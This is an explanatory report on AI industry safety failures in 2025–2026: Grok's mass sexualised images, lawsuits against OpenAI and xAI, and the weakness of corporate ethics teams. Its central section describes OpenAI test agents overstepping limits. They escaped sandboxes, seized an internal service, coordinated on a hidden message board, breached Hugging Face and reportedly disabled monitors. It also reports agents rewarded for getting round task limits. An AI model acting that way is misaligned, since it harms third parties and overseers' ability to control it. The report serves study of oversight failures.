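The company had plenty of warning. Grok's image features had produced nonconsensual sexual pictures as early as August 2024, according to Lawfare. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* quotes a worker on the image generator who, from the spring of 2025, often saw requests to undress people, and who estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Two other sources in the article said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities.

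These warnings conflicted with Elon Musk's wish to make Grok more popular. In meetings he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that Musk told staff shortly before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. Neither report identifies who approved the December release, but both suggest that Musk wanted fewer limits. The people arguing for more limits had little power. xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and X's safety staff struggled to find out who to contact at xAI.

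Some safeguards existed, but they did not reliably stop Grok from making the pictures. xAI's rules banned pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children, and X could delete pictures and suspend accounts. X also compared images with a database of known child abuse material, but the database would not include an image Grok had just made. Virginia's attorney general, who later sued, says Grok was instructed to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

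Better safeguards were available. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Gold that a company can scan a photograph for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He added that this slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Most large AI companies accepted these drawbacks and strictly limited images of real people.

### How researchers counted the images

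Use of the editor surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Two groups estimated how many were sexualised.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, analysed 525,000 of the 4.4 million Grok images for the New York Times. They used one AI model to pick out images of women and another to classify which of those were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or about 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

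The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, also included men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that the sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to the full total, these figures give estimates of about 3 million sexualised images and more than 23,000 sexualised images of children.

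The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images. Chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and software or reviewers may also have misjudged some ages. The larger total of 3 million depends on a definition of "sexualised" that included people in swimwear. It also includes some pictures that people requested of themselves, so it is not a count of nonconsensual images. Even 19,000 sexualised images of children would mean well over a thousand a day.

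### A slow and partial retreat

On 8 January 2026, X limited image creation on the network to paying users, which reduced the number of images but still let those users make them. On 14 January, xAI announced restrictions for everyone, and X said Grok's account would no longer put real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate Grok app and website still produced sexual content in private.

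The gaps persisted. In early February, Reuters published tests in which nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok still made sexualised images, even after the reporters warned it that the people pictured had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

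xAI had a commercial reason to be slow. Siddiqui and colleagues report that daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. The scandal may not have caused all of that growth, but Musk was boasting about Grok's place in the app rankings while the criticism mounted. He said he knew of no naked images of minors, and blamed unexpected results on users who hacked Grok's instructions. That might explain a few strange pictures, but many users had simply asked Grok to undress someone.

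Governments reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, India ordered X to review it, and 35 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to xAI. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists their demands, which included removing the existing images and letting X users stop Grok from editing their pictures. The Pennsylvania Attorney General called the misuse "all too predictable" in his own statement.

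Investigations have moved much more slowly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one on 12 January but decided three weeks later that it had no jurisdiction over xAI and could examine only X. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the case remained open. The European Commission has not finished its investigation either. EU law requires very large platforms to assess their risks, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

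### Do lawsuits change the decision?

Companies might delay a risky launch if they expected to pay for the harm. US states are now testing this idea against both firms.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states consider these harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some also want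 limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide and sex. Many of the states' complaints may concern events before then. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

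Virginia and Oregon sued Grok's makers, SpaceX, X and the former xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), over sexualised images on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, and that for them "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". SpaceX Super Intelligence answered that it bans such images, adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and has sued users who misused Grok. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Ten thousand would cost the companies $25 million, which large firms could easily absorb, while a million would cost $2.5 billion.

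No court has ruled on these claims, so the evidence on whether lawsuits deter AI firms is indirect. ChatGPT for Teens appeared two months after Florida's suit, when OpenAI also faced many private suits. Legal pressure may have helped, although OpenAI could have planned the product earlier. Such pressure seems to have had less effect on Grok. Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public, yet sexual fakes were still on Grok's website that June.

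Much of the states' consumer protection case against both firms rests on what they told the public about their safeguards. A company could therefore reduce that part of its legal risk by making its product safer, or simply by promising less.

Large penalties could still help to create a common standard, because a firm that has to pay for safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI also says it wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

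### A doubt overruled and a misuse left open

The 2025 GPT-4o update and Grok's image editor were both popular with users, and both companies gave that popularity more weight than warnings from their own staff. But OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, and the company had no test that could have confirmed it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, explained the mistake and changed its rules. xAI's managers received a specific warning about a misuse that had already happened. Their first restriction came more than a week after the surge in misuse began, and left the tool available to anyone who paid.

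Immature science partly excuses OpenAI but not xAI. Measuring sycophancy is difficult because someone has to decide where kindness ends and flattery begins. Anyone could have tested Grok's editor in an afternoon by uploading photographs of clothed, consenting adults, asking Grok to undress them and counting how often it complied. The acceptable rate would be close to zero, a much easier limit to set than one for the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic. A standard requiring this test before release would have needed no new research.

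The charge that safety is an afterthought fits Grok well but OpenAI less so. OpenAI prepared and paid for the 2024 tests, and its 2025 review process allowed for expert judgement. But in both cases, the people with doubts could only advise, not delay the launch.

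## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. GPT-4o and Grok caused trouble after their public release, but the model that did most of the damage in this breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach, and testing continued after each one.

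### What OpenAI knew at each date

Most of the timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The models were working as agents, pursuing their tasks alone for long periods.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing went on, and the news did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
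| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the breach, which was then under way | The tests continued |
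| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to evidence linking them to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Its own models were responsible | OpenAI told the public |

The warning in late May was probably the most valuable, because in May and June OpenAI trained the model that later led the attack. During that training, agents sometimes earned rewards for getting round the limits of a task, which made them more likely to do it again. Stopping the runs in May might therefore have changed the model's behaviour, as well as closing a security gap.

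OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that the test was meant to measure hacking ability, so an agent probing a network could look like it was doing its job. Escapes may also have become routine. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed employee who told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before" and that staff always tried to patch the holes but could not patch everything. If most earlier escapes had done no harm and the holes had been patched, another escape would not have seemed a reason to halt a test.

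The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had seized control of a company service, which is serious whatever the test was for. They handled it as an ordinary security incident, taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials, blocking the weakness and reporting it to the supplier. The response was quick and competent, but it closed the route the agents had used without addressing why they had looked for one. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

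The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July also lacked information that others in the company had. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff who responded to an alert on 27 June had traced that alert to the board. OpenAI says these leaders did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. If they had known about the May and June observations as well as the July one, they would have seen a pattern lasting more than five weeks.

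OpenAI then missed the breach itself. An outside review described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, by which time Hugging Face had called in the FBI. The delay also hurt OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its intrusion-detection tool.

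### What employees said

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

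These accounts differ in how much support they have:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Staff saw unauthorised activity in late May and let a test continue in June | OpenAI's own technical report |
| Two employees warned executives about monitoring | Emails that The New York Times viewed |
| Executives wanted fast tests to keep to release dates | The newspaper's reporting. The reply may or may not have been in the emails it saw |
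| No new security measures followed | The two workers, who spoke anonymously |
| Models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests | A Reuters report, which OpenAI has not confirmed |
| OpenAI did not monitor its test systems by default, and staff struggled to keep up with the data | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI later confirmed that some of its monitors did not cover these tests |

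An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article, reports that spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper OpenAI took every safety concern seriously and had channels for reporting them, but needed to improve faster. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

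The emails need to be read with some caution, because a large company receives many internal warnings and reporters are most likely to hear about the ones that came true. The executives may also have been responding to a general worry, before anyone had seen an agent break out. Still, the two employees were worried about monitoring, and OpenAI itself lists poor monitoring among the main reasons it found the breach so late. Their warning is therefore much better evidence than a vague prediction that something would go wrong.

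Staff seem to have been able to raise concerns without fear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then they could raise concerns and disagree openly. They had reason to be critical, since they thought their dismissal unjust (OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information). If they are right, the weakness lay in what happened after someone spoke up. An employee could send a warning to the top of the company, but no rule required anyone there to act on it.

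### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first defence is that the warnings are clearer in hindsight. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have", which is closer to an admission of fault. The hindsight defence helps to excuse the decision in June, when the company was running many tests at once and one alert might have meant little. It is weaker for 5 July, because the responders already had proof that agents had taken over a service.

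The second defence is that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. This explains why it lacked the safeguards of a finished product, but it did not reduce the danger to Hugging Face. OpenAI's safety framework also overlooked the risk from internal models, since it required safeguards during development only for models at the disputed "Critical" level. A dangerous model that stayed inside the company could therefore remain outside the rules for a long time.

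Third, OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. After the breach, it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. A separate AI model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

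There was a good reason to leave out some of these safeguards. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and a model that refuses to hack will score low however skilled it is. But this reason applies only to safeguards that change what a model does. A monitor that alerts a human does not affect the score unless someone intervenes.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. Even so, monitoring these tests would not have required a scientific advance. OpenAI had not yet extended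 its existing technology to some of its riskiest work.

The design of the test added to the danger. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. Its creators had suggested that some might be impossible. OpenAI let agents work on the tasks for far longer than its products allow, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have had a drawback, because a task that no earlier model could solve is a good test of whether a new one is more capable. Letting agents stop and report that a task looked impossible would have had a smaller drawback, and OpenAI now trains its models to do so.

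No outside reviewer has published a full check of this account. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how the agents behaved, but only from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page review therefore left out the May sighting, the June alert and the decision to restart, where the company's choices were most questionable. Government lawyers may eventually learn more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

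### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Three days later, Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted.

The larger disruptions came in August, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, delayed its next major model, Astra, and began to rewrite its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said these steps were not simply a reaction to the breach, because it had separately found that Astra might have reached the Critical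 threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test address the failures of June and July fairly directly. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of any training or test in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the breach. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

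On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they did not think they had a reason to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, if the same alert counted as serious today, they would have to stop the test unless they found a reason within half an hour to let it continue. However, OpenAI decides which alerts are serious, and no outsider checks whether staff follow the rule. The rule also would not have helped with the May sighting unless the team that made it had reported it through the new system.

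OpenAI also barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service, and began building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once. It promised to check the behaviour of models it uses only internally, a first step towards fixing the gap in oversight that let an unreleased model go unnoticed. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

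### Did safety begin only after the harm?

Some critics think the timing of the warnings settles the matter. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames a greedy company for a bad choice and wants its managers replaced. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in the autumn, argues more generally that releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

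OpenAI had done serious safety work before the breach. It had set up monitors, a sealed test environment and an on-call security team, and its own tools raised the alert of 27 June. But it did not extend the monitors to these tests, or write a rule for stopping them, until after another company had been harmed.

Greed also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI ignored the warnings, because ignoring them turned out to be bad for business. Stopping one test in June might have lost the company a few days of results, while the breach lost it two weeks of training, delayed a flagship model and led to several investigations. The staff on call had to weigh a certain delay against a vague danger. If the executives' reply to the two employees was typical, staff also knew that the company was in a hurry. People in that position will often keep going unless a rule requires them to stop.

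Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause is good evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss for safety, since it could have repaired the test system and kept training, as its rivals did. Its prompt disclosure is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, and the company could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

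Both readings fit the facts, but for different months. From August, OpenAI made real sacrifices for caution. Between late May and early July, when caution would have required much smaller ones, it gave its unreleased models less protection than its customers' products, and nobody stopped the tests for long enough to ask why agents kept escaping. It is fair to say that OpenAI treated safety as an afterthought in its internal tests, though not in everything it did.

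### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing, and Meta reported the same. Google has disclosed a similar incident, and in each case the company did not know at the time what its models were doing. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, yet it made much the same mistake of trusting a test environment that its models could leave.

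Some of the blame still belongs to OpenAI. 杨 reports that its models account for the largest number of worrying incidents, more than a dozen, and that experts consider some of them the most serious. The count is an imperfect measure, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, and OpenAI searched millions of records after the breach.

The companies all routinely tested powerful models with weaker safeguards than their customers get, as they raced to release the next one. A safety standard that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered any of these incidents, because they happened during testing.

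## Ethics and safety teams inside AI firms

Before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees could email top executives about weak monitoring, but they could not stop a test. Ethics and safety staff at other technology companies have described a similar position since at least 2019. Their employers hire them to prevent harm but usually leave launch decisions to managers whose success depends on launching.

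### What staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at established technology companies who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. The paper calls them "ethics owners", because employees in Silicon Valley "own" the projects they answer for. Nearly all said their jobs existed largely because of outside pressure, such as the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They had to respond to that criticism without hurting the business. One executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed ethical rules that nobody else had to follow.

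*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", the industry's term for fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Fourteen did this work alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Most said their organisations acted only after bad press or legal pressure, so some staff got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

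*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. It describes the interviewees as "ethics entrepreneurs" who had to win support one colleague at a time. Most colleagues were friendly, but few had to do what the ethics staff recommended. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of an ethics team at their own firm. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

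These samples are small and probably not typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, though people with the worst experiences may also have had the most to lose by talking. The interviews also date from when the industry had barely begun to sell generative AI. They are most useful for explaining how a company full of well-meaning people can ignore its own experts.

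### Why a warning often changes nothing

Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often asked the ethics staff for advice only after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when a basic change such as collecting new data would mean missing the launch date. Gabriel, an interviewee (all names are pseudonyms), thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams asked earlier.

Even when ethics teams gave advice early, it wasn't binding. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule.

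Product managers had their own targets. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said quarterly goals for revenue or monthly users would get in the way, however much people wanted to do a good job. Someone had told him that persuading the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main metrics "would have just changed everything". Similarly, OpenAI gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' unease when it released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

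Ethics staff found it hard to compete on these terms because their successes leave little to measure. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by letting harmful activity spread than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Suppose a team persuades its company to delay a photo editor by a month, at a cost of $5 million in sales, and the delay prevents 10,000 abusive images. The company's accounts will show the lost sales but not the images that were prevented. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so other firms cannot learn from those decisions.

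Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. They can harm ethics workers more than engineers, because ethics workers can lose the personal contacts that all their influence depends on. James had three bosses in three months and lost access to knowledge that might have stopped him repeating old projects.

Speaking up could also damage a career. Dave had started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a product just before launch, without the seniority or protection to do so safely. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) confirms that this strain persists. Women and members of racial minorities felt it most when colleagues expected them to speak for fairness because nobody else on the team did.

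### What has changed since then

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, is the best recent check on these findings. More than 120 of the studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The review is only partly independent confirmation because it includes some of the earlier interview research, but it also covers studies up to August 2025 that report the same problem. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, so they had little reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

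Deng and colleagues also found progress. Before 2023, staff who tested for unfair results often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Later studies describe established procedures, and some teams now consider bias when they first decide what problem a model should solve. Some companies have made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets. Late involvement is therefore probably less common than it was.

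Staff's time and authority for ethics and safety work have improved less. In studies from 2024 and 2025, staff said that tight deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. Start-ups did worse than large companies because they had less money and were more worried about survival. Better tools would not solve all of this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve one organisation's templates and checklists, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who saw no reason to use them.

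### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft published six AI principles in 2018, among them fairness, transparency and accountability. Its ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in a reorganisation in October 2022, leaving about seven, and cut the remaining jobs in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

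The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a staff meeting about the reorganisation. In it John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, said there was very high pressure from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast. An employee asked him to reconsider. He declined, but said the work would continue in the product teams.

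One of the team's last projects was on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests. The team warned that the tool could imitate living artists closely enough to threaten their income, and suggested blocking requests that named them. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began releasing the tool in test countries without this safeguard. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

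Microsoft still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal rules and reviews sensitive projects, and a 2022 standard that requires teams to assess a system's likely effects early on. In 2022 it also withdrew features that were supposed to read people's emotions from their faces, so its principles could lead it to drop a product. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. By the end of the year it counted more than 400, over half of them full-time.

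By these figures, Microsoft had more full-time staff working on responsible AI at the end of 2023 than in the spring, so the layoffs do not show that it had abandoned that work. But the company decides who counts as responsible AI staff, and the team it cut had the unusual job of working with designers while a product was still in development. The staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought they could do the most good at that stage.

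### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

This was a smaller promise than "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggests, because the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, it had promised the team 20. If it had 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 would be only 2%. The promise also set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could give the team little at first without clearly breaking its word.

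Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

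Other staff left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that staffing had fallen from about 30 people to 16 in work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that could do most work as well as people). He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. The figures are a critic's estimate, though he had worked alongside these staff.

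The Next Web describes Superalignment as the first of several safety teams to disappear:

| OpenAI team | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more intelligent than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
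| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company to its mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Disbanded in February 2026, after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Split up by August 2026, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI disputes |

Closing a team does not always end its work. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, reports that the members of Mission Alignment moved to other divisions. OpenAI also strengthened its oversight in September 2024 by giving a board committee the authority to delay a release over safety concerns, a power none of these teams had.

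### The 2026 merger and the departures

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change was needed because demands on safety were increasing as the company trained models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn".

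A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team before a planned public share sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether several groups under one head still count as a team.

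Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several senior people who left during the same months: Heidecke; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Achiam later objected that outsiders could not judge OpenAI's autumn dismissal of three safety employees without knowing what kind of information the employees were accused of mishandling.

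David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned from OpenAI in October. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wrote that sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. Bot Mutiny reports that after three and a half years, Robinson considered himself one of the company's longest-serving employees. In a company that young, each departure can remove much of what the staff remember about past mistakes.

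Resignations are imperfect evidence of a company's priorities, because people also leave when they are tired, have a better offer or can afford to stop working. Executives outside safety were leaving OpenAI too. Leike's and Robinson's resignations deserve more weight than most because both held senior safety jobs and gave specific reasons. They resigned more than two years apart, and both complained that launches took priority over care.

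### How much effort goes into safety?

Companies rarely publish comparable figures on safety staff or spending. The best available numbers count quite different things, and none of them covers 2026:

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3% of AI publications | Papers on safety across the whole field, in a 2024 estimate | Includes universities and misses unpublished company work |
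| 20% of compute | What OpenAI promised Superalignment in 2023 | A promise, based on a fixed amount |
| 16 people, or about 1% of staff | OpenAI employees working on AGI safety in August 2024, by Kokotajlo's count | Leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products |
| Over 400 people, or about 0.2% of staff | Microsoft employees working on responsible AI at the end of 2023 | Many were part-time, and the total includes sales and other staff |
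| Two or three people | xAI's safety team for most of 2025 | Leaves out the safety staff at X |

The estimate for publications comes from a Science article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. No company in the table appears to come near that, but the comparison is rough because the table counts people and papers, not spending.

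The figures are also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company has ten people who work only on safety and 50 engineers who train a chatbot to follow instructions accurately, which makes it both safer and more useful. The company could report 60 safety staff by including the engineers, or ten by leaving them out. A standard could require every developer to report the same few numbers, such as the computing power it used for safety tests and the number of people who worked only on those tests.

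In extreme cases, a safety team can still be too small to do its job. xAI could hardly have checked a chatbot, an image generator and a coding model properly with three people, however talented they were. In larger teams, what the staff can change matters more than how many of them there are.

### The case for putting safety inside product teams

OpenAI's leaders argue that the 2026 merger strengthens safety. Greg Brockman told reporters it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. Safety staff who work beside researchers can learn about a new model months before launch, see how it is trained and suggest changes while they are still easy to make. This addresses the problem of late involvement that Ali and colleagues described.

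A separate safety team can also give other employees an excuse not to act. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, some managers took no action because they assumed that another team was handling responsible AI. One of them, Peter, trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tools he used. A company could therefore hire more safety staff and end up with less careful product managers. On this view, the number of safety teams is a poor measure of effort, and closing one may even be an improvement.

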